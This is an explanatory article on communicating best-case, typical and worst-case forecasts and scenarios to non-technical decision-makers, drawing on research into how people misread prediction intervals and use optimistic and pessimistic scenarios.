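# Communicating Best-Case, Typical and Worst-Case Planning Scenarios to Non-Technical Decision-Makers

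## What best, typical and worst cases are

Best, typical and worst cases describe a favourable, a middle and an unfavourable way that something uncertain could turn out. Analysts prepare them for project costs, tax revenue, hospital admissions or inflation, and give them to people who have to set a budget or staffing level before the outcome is known. These people are usually non-technical decision-makers, meaning executives, ministers, board members or managers who must act on analysis they cannot check.

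The terms "best case", "typical case" and "worst case" have no fixed meanings. One analyst may use "worst case" for a cost that the project has a one-in-ten chance of exceeding, while another may use it for a scenario in which the main supplier goes bankrupt, with no probability attached. Both uses are legitimate in planning, but they support different decisions, and distinguishing them requires a few terms from forecasting.

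### Forecasts and prediction intervals

A forecast is a statement of what someone expects to happen. The simplest kind is a point forecast, which is a single number and is almost never exactly right. The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), the UK's official budget forecaster, said in 2023 that a single-point forecast "has virtually no chance of being correct" (quoted in New Statesman, 2025). This would be true even for a perfect forecaster, because a cost can take any of millions of values. Each exact value has a tiny chance of occurring, so only a range can have a sizeable chance of including the actual cost.

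*Prediction Intervals* (Chatfield, 1998) defines a prediction interval as a lower and an upper limit between which the future value should lie with a stated probability. The limits are percentiles, which are values that the outcome has a stated chance of staying below. A cost has a 10% chance of staying below its P10 and a 90% chance of staying below its P90, so the range from P10 to P90 is an 80% prediction interval.

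*Choice under uncertainty*, a chapter of a forecasting textbook, gives the example of a product with a point forecast of 500 units. Past forecast errors had a standard deviation (a measure of the typical miss) of 20 units. If the errors follow a normal bell curve, the 95% prediction interval runs from 460.8 to 539.2 units.

People often confuse this range with a confidence interval, which shows the uncertainty in a fixed quantity such as the long-run average. With 100 past observations of the same product, the 95% confidence interval for average demand would be only about 496 to 504. If a manager used that as the range for next week's sales, demand would fall outside it more than four weeks in five.

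### One work package, five numbers

A work package is a self-contained part of a larger project with its own budget. Its cost is uncertain, and the uncertainty is lopsided because the cost can't fall below zero but has no upper limit. A common way to describe such a cost is the lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the cost follows the bell curve.

| Figure | Cost ($ million) | Meaning | Chance of a higher cost |
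|---|---|---|---|
| P10 | 6.25 | The cost has a 10% chance of staying below it | 90% |
| Mode | 8.7 | Single most likely value, the peak of the curve | 64% |
| Median | 10 | Even chances on either side | 50% |
| Mean | 10.7 | Probability-weighted average | 43% |
| P90 | 16 | The cost has a 90% chance of staying below it | 10% |

All five figures can be calculated from the median and a spread, σ. The P90 is 1.6 times the median, so σ is ln(1.6) ÷ 1.2816, or about 0.367. (On a bell curve, a tenth of the area lies more than 1.2816 standard deviations above the middle.) The P10 is the median divided by 1.6, the mode is the median × e^(−σ²), and the mean is the median × e^(σ²/2). The mode, median and mean are almost equal when σ is close to zero and move apart as it grows, with the mode always lowest and the mean highest.

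A request for the "average case" has three valid answers here: $8.7 million (the mode), $10 million (the median) and $10.7 million (the mean). Forecasters differ in which one they give. *Central reservations* (Taylor, 2026), a speech by a member of the Bank of England's interest-rate committee, describes the Bank's central forecast as the committee's judgement of the most likely path, which is a mode. *Do you take a deliberately cautious view in your forecasts* explains that the OBR aims for a 50% chance of the outcome falling on either side of its central forecast, which makes that forecast a median. The forecasting software aeon defines a point forecast as the expected value, which is a mean.

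An analyst may correctly call $8.7 million the most likely cost, but an executive who budgets that amount has a 64% chance of overspending. The mean is useful across many such packages because it is their average cost and the only one of the three figures that always adds up correctly from one package to the next.

The cost can also fall outside the range from P10 to P90. The package has a one in ten chance of costing less than $6.25 million and a one in ten chance of costing more than $16 million. When it costs more than $16 million, the average is about $19.3 million. Overall, there is a one in a hundred chance that it costs more than $23.5 million. *Choice under uncertainty* calls the ends of a prediction interval a "best case" and a "worst case", with the warning that reality may still fall outside them, though with a very small probability. That is true of a 99% interval, but for an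 80% interval, such as P10 to P90, the probability is one in five.

Because the example is a cost, its best case sits at the low end. For revenue the P90 would be the good news.

### Scenarios, and why they may have no probability

A scenario describes one way the future could unfold. The *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) of the IPCC, the UN's climate science panel, separates scenarios from forecasts by calling scenarios alternative images "without ascribed likelihoods". EFRAG's *Scenario*, a definition for company sustainability reporting in the EU, likewise distinguishes scenarios from predictions and forecasts.

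*Scenario design for infectious disease projections* (Runge, Shea and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes a forecast, which estimates what will probably happen and accounts for all uncertainty about the assumptions, from a scenario projection, which estimates what would happen *if* certain conditions held. A scenario projection can still include probabilities, such as an 80% chance that the cost will fall within a given range if the supplier fails, but it usually doesn't include the probability that the supplier will fail.

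Analysts leave that probability out for several reasons. Some conditions are the decision-maker's own choices. A health minister deciding whether to vaccinate children wants to compare the futures with and without vaccination, and an estimate of how likely she is to approve it would not help her. For other conditions, such as the length of a war, there may be no sound basis for a probability. And some scenarios are meant to prompt preparation for extremes. OTexts' *Scenario forecasting*, from an online forecasting textbook, notes that each scenario-based forecast may have a low probability, but that writing down a best, middle and worst case can start contingency planning early. The UK government's "reasonable worst case" began as a tool for this kind of preparation.

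Modellers use some of these terms inconsistently. At a workshop on pandemic modelling, Marc Baguelin of Imperial College London stressed the differences between projections, scenarios, reasonable worst cases and estimates of the current state, all of which people call "forecasts". According to *Redefining pandemic preparedness*, he uses "projection" for a result that assumes present conditions stay constant, whereas Runge and colleagues use it for the output of a scenario in which conditions change.

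After conflict in the Middle East drove up energy prices, the Bank of England's April *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) replaced its usual central forecast with three scenarios. They differed in the path of energy prices and in how strongly wages and other prices would follow. British inflation peaked at 3.6% in Scenario A, 3.7% in B and 6.2% in C, and the Bank did not label any of them as central.

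Taylor says that none of the published paths was the Bank's best guess, and that a path built on its traditional assumptions would have run between A and B. But a reader used to three cases would naturally take B as the typical one. Taylor credits Charles Goodhart, a former committee member, with observing that an odd number of scenarios can be unfortunate for this reason. Bank staff set energy prices in scenario C at roughly the 95th percentile implied by options markets, but that does not make 6.2% the 95th percentile of inflation.

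### Two kinds of uncertainty

All the figures for the work package depend on the same set of assumptions, such as the chosen supplier staying in business. Even if the supplier does stay in business, the cost will vary with weather, wages and small estimation errors. A range can cover that variation without accounting at all for the chance that the supplier fails.

*Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a person who flips a coin and covers it before looking. If the coin is fair, the probability of heads is one half. But a US penny spun on its edge reportedly lands heads only about 20% of the time, and a coin from a trickster may have two heads. Each account of the coin has its own probability of heads, and knowing those probabilities is not enough to tell which account is true.

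The same paper also distinguishes chance, which nobody can know in advance, from ignorance, which more information could remove. The covered coin has already landed, so the uncertainty about it is ignorance, even though "one half" describes it perfectly well. For a planner, knowing which assumptions a range takes for granted is more useful than knowing whether the uncertainty comes from chance or ignorance.

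Sometimes an analyst can combine the two uncertainties. Suppose the supplier's failure would raise every figure for the work package by half, to a median of $15 million and a P90 of $24 million. Without an estimate of how likely failure is, the analyst can only show two scenarios. If the analyst puts the chance of failure at 20%, the two can be merged into one forecast, in which the chance of a cost above $16 million rises from 10% to about 17% and the P90 rises to about $18.2 million. Runge and colleagues require that the scenarios together represent the full uncertainty about the influential factors and that each has a likelihood. Taylor's complaint that scenarios "cannot provide a baseline probability distribution" is fair for sets that fail those conditions, as most do.

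*Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response* (Howerton, Contamin and colleagues, 2023) tested both the scenarios' assumptions and the projections based on them. The Hub combined the work of several modelling teams. New virus variants that the scenarios had not anticipated arrived, on average, 22 weeks into the projection period. In the weeks when a scenario's assumptions had stayed close to events, the combined models' 95% intervals contained 79% of the weekly case counts, and the median figure for individual models was only 40%. A health official using the projections therefore faced a fair chance that a scenario's assumptions would fail within months, and ranges that were too narrow even while the assumptions held.

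Ranges are often too narrow. Chatfield attributes this partly to formulas that assume the chosen model is correct, and partly to changes in the environment after the analyst has fitted the model. However, *Choice under uncertainty* reports the somewhat surprising result that prediction intervals in the M5 forecasting competition contained the actual values as often as they were meant to. Still, a P90 from a single model is safest to read as "90%, if the model is right".

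A scenario drawn as a single line states its assumptions but does not show how much the outcome could still vary if they all came true. The OBR's *Forecast evaluation report* (2026) points to this kind of variation in the public finances, where the cost of policy measures would remain uncertain even to someone confident about the path of the economy.

### What three cases give a decision-maker

Decision-makers often ask for one number because somebody has to sign a contract for a definite sum. Chatfield describes a sales manager who wants a single "target" for demand and is unwilling or unable to deal with a range, but still faces the risks of overstocking and running out. *Presenting and communicating uncertainty*, a guide for UK government analysts, warns that only the central figures may remain as a briefing is passed upwards. A minister may then be told about the $10 million but not the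 $16 million.

Asking for one number confuses a forecast with a decision. *Choice under uncertainty* describes a firm that forecasts sales of 100,000 units, sets its sales staff a target of 110,000 to motivate them, and orders 120,000 from the manufacturer in case demand is high. Each figure is sensible for its purpose, but only the first is a forecast.

For the work package, an executive who sees only the median cannot tell whether a sensible reserve is $1 million or $6 million. She also cannot see that the bad case is $6 million above the median while the good case is $3.75 million below it. Above all, she cannot choose how much risk to carry. A $10 million budget has an even chance of falling short, and a $16 million budget has a one-in-ten chance. Which is better depends on how painful it would be to come back for more money and on what else the extra $6 million could be used for. The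 executive should make those judgements, but an analyst who supplies a single figure makes them for her. The UK guide tells analysts to discuss the level of risk that the decision-maker wants to plan for, instead of defaulting to a 95% interval.

Percentiles alone don't show what would cause an outcome. A P90 of $16 million helps a board decide how much to hold in reserve, but a scenario in which the supplier fails gives the board something to watch for and a reason to arrange a second supplier before signing.

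## How people misread a range

A range of $6.25 million to $16 million helps an executive only if they know what the two ends represent. In experiments, a sizeable minority of readers misinterpret the ends. Many of the rest misjudge how likely the values in between are, or treat any outcome outside the range as proof that the forecast was wrong.

### Taking the ends for two separate forecasts

*The Advantages of Predictive Interval Forecasts for Non‐Expert Users* (Savelli and Joslyn, 2013) reports three experiments in which people used weather forecasts to estimate temperatures and decide on precautions, such as issuing a freeze warning. Some participants saw only a single temperature, while others also saw an 80% prediction interval, which some versions showed as a bracket. In one example, the best forecast for the daytime high was 41°F, in the middle of a bracket from 38°F to 44°F, and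 a prominent key explained each number.

The experimenters asked for the most likely daytime high, which was about 41°F. But 36% of the participants who saw the bracket thought its upper end was the day's high and its lower end was the night's low, according to *Visualizing Uncertainty for Non-Expert End Users* (Joslyn and Savelli, 2021), a later review by the same two psychologists.

A reader who sees a temperature at each end of a line can easily mistake the two numbers for the day's high and low, which weather websites often show. That reading gives her a complete and sensible forecast, so she has no reason to study the key. Asked for the likely high, she answers 44°F, which the day will probably not reach. Asked for the night's low, she gives a number that is probably too low, and may issue a freeze warning for a night that will probably stay above freezing. She would have done better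 to ignore the bracket and read the number in the middle.

Joslyn and Savelli call this a "deterministic construal error", meaning that the reader takes a display of uncertainty for a definite statement. They first suspected that their graphic was causing it, so they tried a bracket with broken lines and a bar with blurred ends, both recommended by visualization experts for showing uncertainty. They also turned the bracket around so that people would read the best forecast first, and drew a separate line connecting the real high to the real low. People still made the error, even when the forecast gave only the best temperature and a plus-or-minus figure, which meant they had to do arithmetic to reach the wrong answer.

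The error almost disappeared when the researchers replaced the drawing with a text forecast, which 94% of participants read correctly. Joslyn and Savelli (2022), in *Corrigendum*, give the wording as "80% chance that the daytime high will be between 38F and 44F". The wording alone can't explain the improvement, because one of the drawings that people misread contained a nearly identical sentence. Perhaps people who see a picture decide what it means before they read anything. In these experiments, participants made equally good decisions with the text and with the drawings.

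Practice also helped in a follow-up experiment by Joslyn, Nemec and Savelli, where people made the error less often after their first attempt at using the bracket. Having the experimenter read the key aloud at the start did not help.

It is uncertain how far this carries over to budgets. Joslyn and Savelli expect the error in any field, because one definite outcome is easier to think about than many possible ones, but their examples all come from weather and climate. Temperature ranges are also unusually easy to misread this way, because every day does have a high and a low. With a cost range, a board member could take $6.25 million and $16 million for the prices of a basic and a full version of the work, or for two rival quotations, but the 36% figure is weak evidence of how many would.

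Experts also misread maps of probability. In one study described by Joslyn and Savelli, a third of professional weather forecasters looked at a map of the chance of rain and thought stronger colours meant more rain. In another, almost half of a group of specialists in fields such as emergency management and energy thought a grey area on a temperature outlook map meant normal temperatures, when it showed the probability of near-normal ones.

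Most studies would miss errors like these because researchers tell participants at the start that the display shows uncertainty. Joslyn and Savelli recommend asking people what they think a display means before telling them anything about it. An analyst can do the same with a colleague from another department before a briefing.

The range is still worth showing despite these misreadings. Savelli and Joslyn's participants were better at spotting unreliable forecasts when they had an interval. They also expected a narrower spread of outcomes than people who saw a single temperature, who had apparently imagined more uncertainty than there was. *Probabilistic Interval Forecasts* (Grounds, Joslyn and Otsuka, 2017) found that intervals improve decisions for a wide group of users as well as for undergraduates, regardless of education.

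### Evenly spread or bunched in the middle

A reader who understands that the range describes one uncertain cost still has to judge how likely each value in it is. *At Home on the Range?* (Dieckmann, Peters and Gregory, 2015) reports three studies in which these judgments varied widely. Some people thought values near the middle were most likely, as on a bell curve, while others thought every value was equally likely. More people assumed a bell curve when the range included a best estimate, and a simple graphic made people's readings more alike.

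In one study, more numerate participants were more likely to assume that the values in a range follow a bell curve. But Rinne and Mazzocco (2013), in *Inferring uncertainty from interval estimates*, found that highly numerate people were more likely to assume the values are spread evenly. An analyst therefore can't tell from a finance director's skill with numbers which distribution she has in mind.

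Some people also assume an even spread in data already collected. Wilmer and Kerns asked people to draw the data they thought lay behind a bar graph of averages. One in three drew roughly the same amount of data across the whole range, without the thin tails most real data have.

For the $10 million work package, both pictures are wrong. If we cut the range from P10 to P90 into three equal parts, the chances are:

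| Cost ($ million) | Actual chance |
|---|---|
| Below 6.25 | 10% |
| 6.25 to 9.5 | 34% |
| 9.5 to 12.75 | 30% |
| 12.75 to 16 | 15% |
| Above 16 | 10% |

A reader who assumes an even spread thinks that a cost between $12.75 million and $16 million is as likely as one between $6.25 million and $9.5 million, but it is less than half as likely. A reader who assumes a bell curve expects the cost to centre on the middle of the range, about $11.1 million, which is more than $1 million too high. A bell curve is right for many temperature forecasts, but for a lopsided cost it is only partly better than an even spread. Printing the median next to the range at least corrects the centre.

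A range also leaves room for wishful thinking when nobody has said which values in it are more likely. Two further studies found that people's motivations and worldviews affected how likely they thought different values in an ambiguous range were. Differences in numeracy and reasoning ability did not account for this, and the effect weakened when the correct interpretation was clear. A minister who wants the project can read "$6.25 million to $16 million" as "probably about $8 million", and an opponent can read it as "could easily be $15 million", without either contradicting the analyst.

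Replacing a numerical range with a label also has problems. Dieckmann, Peters and colleagues (2012), in *Making sense of uncertainty*, compared numerical ranges with labels that rated the uncertainty as high or low. The labels could draw attention to uncertainty that people might have overlooked, but some participants gave them so much weight that their choices conflicted with their own values. People who saw the numerical ranges did better on questions about a specific outcome.

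### Right inside the range, wrong outside it

Once the real cost is known, people judge the analyst by the range. In *The boundary effect*, Teigen, Løhre and Hohle (2018) showed people a forecast and an outcome and asked them to rate how correct the forecast had been, from 1 to 7.

In one experiment, 248 Americans recruited through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, read two geologists' predictions of how far a flood would extend. Geologist A gave a 50% probability that the water would extend 4 to 7 km, and Geologist B gave a 90% probability that it would extend 2 to 9 km. The forecasts are consistent because both fit almost exactly the same bell curve, centred on 5.5 km, and B reported a wider part of it.

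The participants then learned that the flood had reached 2, 3, 8 or 9 km, all outside Geologist A's range and within B's. On average, they rated B 6.1 and A 3.2. They marked A's forecast as wrong even though A had said there was an even chance that the outcome would fall outside the range.

A closer best estimate did not make up for a range that missed the outcome. In an experiment with 170 Norwegian psychology students, some read a forecast that a flood would reach 2 to 8 km, most likely 5 km, and others read a forecast of 5 to 7 km, most likely 6 km. The flood reached 8 km. The second forecast had the closer best estimate, but students rated it as less correct. Stating the confidence levels made no difference, and the gap in ratings was even larger among the more numerate students.

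Where the outcome fell within the range hardly mattered either. Another 180 students judged a hydrologist's forecast that a lake would rise by 20 to 60 cm. They thought it about equally correct whether the lake rose by 40, 50 or 60 cm, and much less correct at 70 cm. A forecast of "40 cm" seemed less correct the further the actual rise was from 40 cm. Ratings of the hydrologists' expertise and trustworthiness followed a similar pattern.

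People rated ranges that narrowly missed the outcome better than ranges that missed it by more. Teigen and colleagues accept that there is no single correct way to grade one range against one outcome. But if a forecaster says a range has a 50% chance of containing the outcome, a single miss is very weak evidence against her.

In one experiment, two geologists forecast an eruption, one with a narrow range and one with a wide range. When neither gave probabilities, 88% of participants thought the geologist with the narrow range was more certain, and 87% thought that geologist used more advanced models. After the eruption, participants rated the geologist with the wide range more highly. An analyst may therefore gain credit for a narrow range when a board approves a budget and lose it when auditors review the outcome. When the geologists stated probabilities, 87% of participants recognised the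 wide forecast as the more certain one, but participants still judged the forecasts by whether the outcome fell inside the range.

Widening every range is risky because people may reject a range that is too wide to be useful. Teigen and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Yaniv and Foster about the air distance between Chicago and New York, which is 713 miles. In it, 90% of participants preferred the estimate "730–780 miles", which is wrong, to "700–1500 miles", which is right but nearly useless. Participants were asked which estimate they preferred, not which was more accurate, so this result can be consistent with findings about judged accuracy.

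The boundary effect is almost certain to cause trouble in an organisation with many budgets. If a department has ten unrelated work packages, each with a perfectly calibrated 80% range, there is an 89% chance that at least one will end up outside its range. A board that treats every such case as an error will find fault with the analysts nearly every time. It would learn more by counting how many of the ranges held and comparing that with the expected eight out of ten.

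The participants in these experiments were online workers or Norwegian students judging fictional experts, and none stood to gain or lose money on the forecast. The effect also depends on wording. When a hydrologist said that the lake "can" rise by 60 cm, students considered a rise of 70 cm fairly well predicted.

### Mistaking height for width

Staffing forecasts usually cover many days, so the range appears as a band across a chart. The band's vertical position shows how many staff the ward may need, and its thickness shows how uncertain that number is. Both change from day to day, which gives readers another way to misread the range.

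Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026), in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, tested such a chart with 16 staff at one hospital. Twelve were ward managers or assistant ward managers who draw up shift plans, and four were registered nurses. The software forecast care demand and unplanned staff absences for the next 30 days. One version showed only a line for the most likely value. A second added a pale band for the 95% prediction interval and a button that opened a short explanation, which ended "The wider the area, the more uncertain the forecast." A third also showed how the previous month's forecasts had compared with what happened.

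The researchers asked participants to pick out particular days and scored their answers from 0 to 1. The score, called F1, falls when someone picks a wrong day or misses a correct one.

| Days to identify | Line only | Line and band | Line, band and past accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action needed | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Lowest care demand | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| Most absences | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
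| Least uncertain demand forecast | – | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| Most uncertain absence forecast | – | 0.31 | 0.50 |

Participants did far worse on the two questions about uncertainty because, as their spoken comments showed, they looked for the highest or lowest point of the band instead of its widest or narrowest point. Suppose the band runs from 10 to 12 nurses on Monday and from 5 to 10 on Tuesday. Tuesday is more uncertain, but someone making this mistake picks Monday because the band is higher there. The mistake is understandable, since people read everything else on the chart by height.

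The misreading persisted even among people who had read the explanation. Showing participants past accuracy helped them find more of the days with the most uncertain absence forecasts, but their scores on the other uncertainty question were, if anything, lower. Participants scored high on spotting days that needed action, but this is less reassuring because the software highlighted those days.

The band also lowered people's average confidence in their decisions, from 5.0 out of 7 with the line alone to 3.9 with the band. Rollwagen and colleagues see this as a drawback of the band, though some loss of confidence is a reasonable response to learning that a forecast is uncertain. Confidence was unrelated to how well people did the tasks, so we can't tell from the experiment whether it fell because people understood the uncertainty or because they were confused. One participant asked what to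 do with the uncertainty, while another suggested planning extra staff for days when the absence forecast was very uncertain.

These results seem to contradict two earlier studies in which, according to Rollwagen and colleagues, people understood prediction intervals without any explanation. One is an experiment by Leffrang and Müller on forecasts over time. The other is the temperature follow-up by Joslyn, Nemec and Savelli, which conflicts with these results less than it seems to. Some of those participants misread the bracket at first, and hearing an explanation did not help them either, but they improved by using the bracket. The nurses had much less chance to practise, although one reported feeling more confident by the third attempt.

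The tasks also differed. A person deciding on a freeze warning only has to check whether 32°F lies inside the range, while the nurses had to compare the widths of a moving band across eleven days. People can often use an interval they can't explain, and Joslyn and Savelli report that most participants in one of their earlier studies could not describe a prediction interval accurately. Rollwagen and colleagues never asked the nurses to make a decision that depended on the band, such as how many extra staff to book for a shift, so their study is good evidence that planners struggle to say which days are uncertain but weaker evidence that they would plan badly.

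The difference in tasks probably explains more than any difference between nurses and other people, but this is a guess, and an experiment that gave both groups the same tasks would be better evidence. Chance may also have played a part, since there were only 16 participants. The researchers drew the intervals by hand to suit the questions, and the invented ward did not always match the participants' own, which may have added to the confusion.

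### Officials and the width of an interval

Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, provide a rarer kind of evidence, from people who work on government programmes. They recruited 400 participants through the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank, mostly at workshops and the banks' headquarters. About a fifth were policymakers, such as programme officers and mid-level ministry staff, and the rest were researchers or staff of aid agencies and development banks.

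Each participant estimated how much a hypothetical programme, such as free school meals, would raise school enrolment, giving a probability for each of a set of possible effects. The experimenters then showed them results from two imaginary studies, with narrow, wide or no confidence intervals, and asked for a new estimate.

A wide interval means that a study's result is imprecise, so it should change people's minds less. Vivalt and Coville compared the participants with an ideal reasoner who follows Bayes' rule, the standard formula for combining old beliefs with new evidence. The weight that such a reasoner gives to a new result is

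weight = (old uncertainty)² ÷ [(old uncertainty)² + (uncertainty of the new result)²]

where each uncertainty is a standard deviation. Suppose that an official expects the programme to raise enrolment by 2 percentage points, with an uncertainty of 2 points, and a new study finds a rise of 4. If the study's uncertainty is 1 point, its weight is 4 ÷ 5, and the official should now expect a rise of 3.6 points. If the study's uncertainty is 4 points, the weight is only 4 ÷ 20, and the new estimate should be 2.4.

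The participants gave too little weight to this distinction. They also ended up overconfident, with 95% ranges for the true effect that were 31% narrower than the ideal reasoner's. They revised their estimates more in response to good news than to bad, which fits the finding that people read ambiguous ranges to suit their views. Vivalt and Coville found no significant difference in these biases between policymakers, practitioners and researchers, so research training apparently did not prevent them.

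This is indirect evidence about budget ranges, because the confidence intervals described a programme's effect, whereas a P10-to-P90 range describes a future cost. The participants were also unusual. Many had chosen to attend a week-long workshop on measuring whether programmes work, so if anything they probably pay more attention to intervals than most of their colleagues do.

The presentation of the evidence made some difference. People came closer to the ideal when they saw a study's sample size instead of the equivalent confidence interval. In a separate exercise about temperatures, adding the interquartile range, which contains the middle half of the possible values, made them more responsive to new information. A budget paper can easily include this range too. For the work package, the writer would state that the cost has an 80% chance of falling between $6.25 million and $16 million,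 and an even chance of falling between $7.8 million and $12.8 million.

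## What people do with a best case and a worst case

A best case and a worst case often come with a story about how each would happen, such as a supplier delivering early or going bankrupt. Managers hope the bad story will make an optimistic planner more cautious, which a bare range may not do. In most experiments on this question, the bad story had little effect on people's forecasts of their own work, and in one experiment a pair of stories made forecasts worse.

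### Why the realistic case is close to the best case

People tend to believe their own project will go to plan even when they know most similar projects ran late. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky named this the planning fallacy in 1979. The Sydney Opera House is a famous example. In 1957 its planners expected it to open in early 1963 for $7 million, but a scaled-down version opened in 1973 for $102 million.

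Big public projects are unreliable evidence for a mental bias, because their promoters may deliberately understate the cost to win approval. In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994) studied everyday tasks instead. In their first study, they telephoned 37 Canadian students who were close to finishing an undergraduate thesis. Each student gave a best estimate of the finishing date, as well as the dates they would expect if everything went as well, or as poorly, as it possibly could.

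| Prediction | Average days to finish | Students who finished by then |
|---|---|---|
| Everything goes well | 27.4 | 11% |
| Best estimate | 33.9 | 30% |
| Everything goes poorly | 48.6 | 49% |
| Actual time | 55.5 | – |

The actual average would be higher still if it included four students who hadn't finished two semesters later.

All three of the students' dates were too early, including the worst case. Their best estimate was only 31% of the way from the best case to the worst, but that alone is not a mistake. Delays, like the work package's cost, are usually lopsided, with the median nearer the best case.

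In another of these studies, students thought aloud while predicting when they would finish a school project. On average, 71% of a student's thoughts concerned plans for doing the work, 3% concerned things that might go wrong, and 1% concerned past problems. A plan is a set of steps that ends with a finished project, so a forecast based on one is already close to a best case. Most students could remember a project that had run late. But they explained the delay by causes that were more temporary and more specific to that project than the causes they gave for a friend's delay, and a one-off cause gives no reason to expect another delay.

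Newby-Clark, Ross and colleagues (2000), in *People Focus on Optimistic Scenarios and Disregard Pessimistic Scenarios*, directly compared the realistic case with the other two. In the first of five experiments, 78 students each chose an assignment due in the next three weeks and described in detail how they would complete it in a best-case, realistic or worst-case scenario, assigned at random. Each student gave the finishing date their scenario implied, then predicted when they would actually finish. Four outside raters scored the scenarios for optimism.

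| Average for each group | Best case | Realistic | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimism (1 to 10, outside raters) | 8.47 | 7.36 | 2.65 |
| Problems mentioned | 0.13 | 0.48 | 5.85 |
| Plausibility (0 to 10, the writer) | 7.38 | 8.63 | 4.22 |
| Finish implied by the scenario (days before deadline) | 2.37 | 1.43 | −0.74 |
| Finish actually predicted (days before deadline) | 1.51 | 1.06 | 1.37 |

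The realistic scenarios were only slightly less optimistic than the best cases. At most half of them contained any problems, while the worst cases averaged nearly six. A manager who asks a project team for all three cases may therefore get two scenarios close to the plan and one disaster, with none that covers the ordinary delays most projects meet.

### Writing a worst case leaves the forecast where it was

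The students who wrote a worst case described finishing most of a day late, but then predicted that they would finish 1.37 days early. The three groups' predictions did not differ significantly. Overall, students expected to finish 1.35 days before the deadline but finished almost exactly on it. Although no student predicted missing the deadline, 20% of them missed it.

The students had a reasonable defence for giving the worst cases little weight, because the instructions asked for an account in which things go as poorly as they possibly can, which rarely happens. Both the writers and the outside raters found the worst cases less plausible than the others, so perhaps a milder bad case would have had more influence.

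The second experiment tested this with 107 students. They described how they would complete an assignment, then twice imagined that events had gone differently and wrote a new scenario. Although the experimenters never asked for pessimistic scenarios, the later ones were less optimistic. They still contained far fewer problems than the worst cases in the first experiment.

In the three scenarios, the students would finish 1.87, 1.66 and 0.88 days before the deadline. The students themselves predicted finishing 1.73 days early, and only the date from the first scenario helped to explain that prediction statistically. Those whose finishing times the researchers could check finished 0.98 days early on average, very close to the date in the third scenario. Yet the students had rated that scenario's plausibility at only 3.03 out of 10, compared with 7.97 for the first.

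Perhaps the bad scenarios had no influence because they came last. In the third experiment, each of 99 students wrote a best case followed by a worst case, wrote them in the reverse order, or wrote neither before predicting when they would finish. Again the groups' predictions did not differ significantly. However, students who wrote the worst case first predicted finishing 1.17 days early, against 2.01 days for those who wrote nothing. With roughly 33 students per group and predictions that varied by several days from person to person, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect of that size. Newby-Clark and colleagues reply that their later experiments found effects with similar numbers of people, but the clearest of those effects was very large, so it doesn't show that the third experiment could have detected a modest one.

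The fourth experiment separated how bad a scenario was from how believable it was. About five weeks before Canada's tax deadline of 30 April, 98 students wrote a story about completing their own tax return. The story had to be either optimistic, with the return posted on 2 April, or pessimistic, with the return posted on the last day, and either plausible or implausible. To hide the purpose, the experimenters said they were collecting material for a study of how people detect exaggeration. They then asked the students, as if it were an afterthought, to predict when they would really finish.

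| Story the student wrote | Predicted finish (days before deadline) |
|---|---|
| Optimistic and plausible | 19.5 |
| Optimistic and implausible | 11.9 |
| Pessimistic and plausible | 14.0 |
| Pessimistic and implausible | 15.8 |

A believable good story made people predict an earlier finish than an unbelievable one did, but believability made no significant difference for bad stories. The evidence is weaker than in the first two experiments because the combined effect of tone and believability was on the usual threshold of statistical significance. Every group also wrote a story, so we can't tell whether a believable bad story lowered expectations a little or a believable good one raised them.

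Using the worst case as the forecast would often correct planners' estimates on average, but it could make the estimate for any one project better or worse. In the second and third experiments, the dates from pessimistic scenarios were more accurate than those from optimistic ones. In the first experiment, however, the worst-case dates were as inaccurate as the others, and in the thesis study the worst-case date missed by 23.2 days on average, compared with 22.6 for the best estimate. The worst-case date was more accurate for students who had been far too optimistic, but much too late for others. A department adding up forty projects would still gain from the correction, because errors in the two directions partly cancel.

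### Using someone else's worst case

In the fifth experiment, 98 other students each read one of the tax stories and predicted when its writer had really finished. They also saw the instructions, so they knew the writer had been asked for a good or bad story.

The stories still strongly affected readers' predictions. Readers of an optimistic story predicted a finish 21.6 days before the deadline, compared with 6.4 days for readers of a pessimistic one. Where the true date was known, readers of optimistic stories expected the return about nine days too early, and readers of pessimistic stories about seven days too late.

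Newby-Clark and colleagues conclude that people ignore their own worst cases because they want the project to go well, whereas a reader has no such wish about a stranger's taxes. The comparison between writers and readers isn't clean, since the readers knew less about the writer's circumstances and were reading a story instead of composing one. Wanting a good outcome also can't be the full explanation. In an earlier study by Hoch, graduating students explained why their job search might go badly, and this did affect their forecasts, although they surely cared about getting a job. Newby-Clark and colleagues suggest that the difference is control. A student can't make an employer hire her, but she can imagine borrowing a friend's computer if her own breaks down, so she keeps her original completion date.

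Like the person doing the taxes, a project manager has a stake in the project and some control over it. The board that reads her worst case is closer to the strangers. We should therefore expect her to discount the supplier's bankruptcy even as she writes it down, and some board members to take it for the likely outcome. Outsiders would give a less optimistic forecast, but they tend to overestimate how long work will take. In a study by Buehler and colleagues, students took an average of 6.8 days to finish a computer assignment. They had predicted 5.5 days, while observers predicted 8.5.

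### Scenarios alongside past data

Planners in businesses and public services usually have past figures as well as stories. *When providing optimistic and pessimistic scenarios can be detrimental* (Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal, 2019) reports a test of the combination on 68 business students taking a forecasting course at Bilkent University in Turkey. The students saw 20 weeks of demand for each of six phones and tablets. For each product, they forecast demand in week 21, said how sure they were that the forecast would be within 5% of the actual figure, and decided how many units to make. They could make no more than 750 units in total.

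One group saw only the charts. A second also read a mildly optimistic and a mildly pessimistic scenario for each product, and a third read strongly worded versions of both. For one phone, the optimistic scenario described happy customers and favourable reviews, and the pessimistic one described a dispute with the supplier of a key part.

The experimenters had generated all the demand figures by adding random noise to a constant 125 units, so the ideal forecast was always 125. The students' forecasts missed it by these amounts on average:

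| Information | Average error (units) |
|---|---|
| Charts only | 16.88 |
| Charts and mild scenarios | 24.27 |
| Charts and strong scenarios | 23.37 |
| Forecasting software, charts only | 10.67 |

The scenarios increased the error by roughly 40%. Whether their wording was mild or strong made no significant difference.

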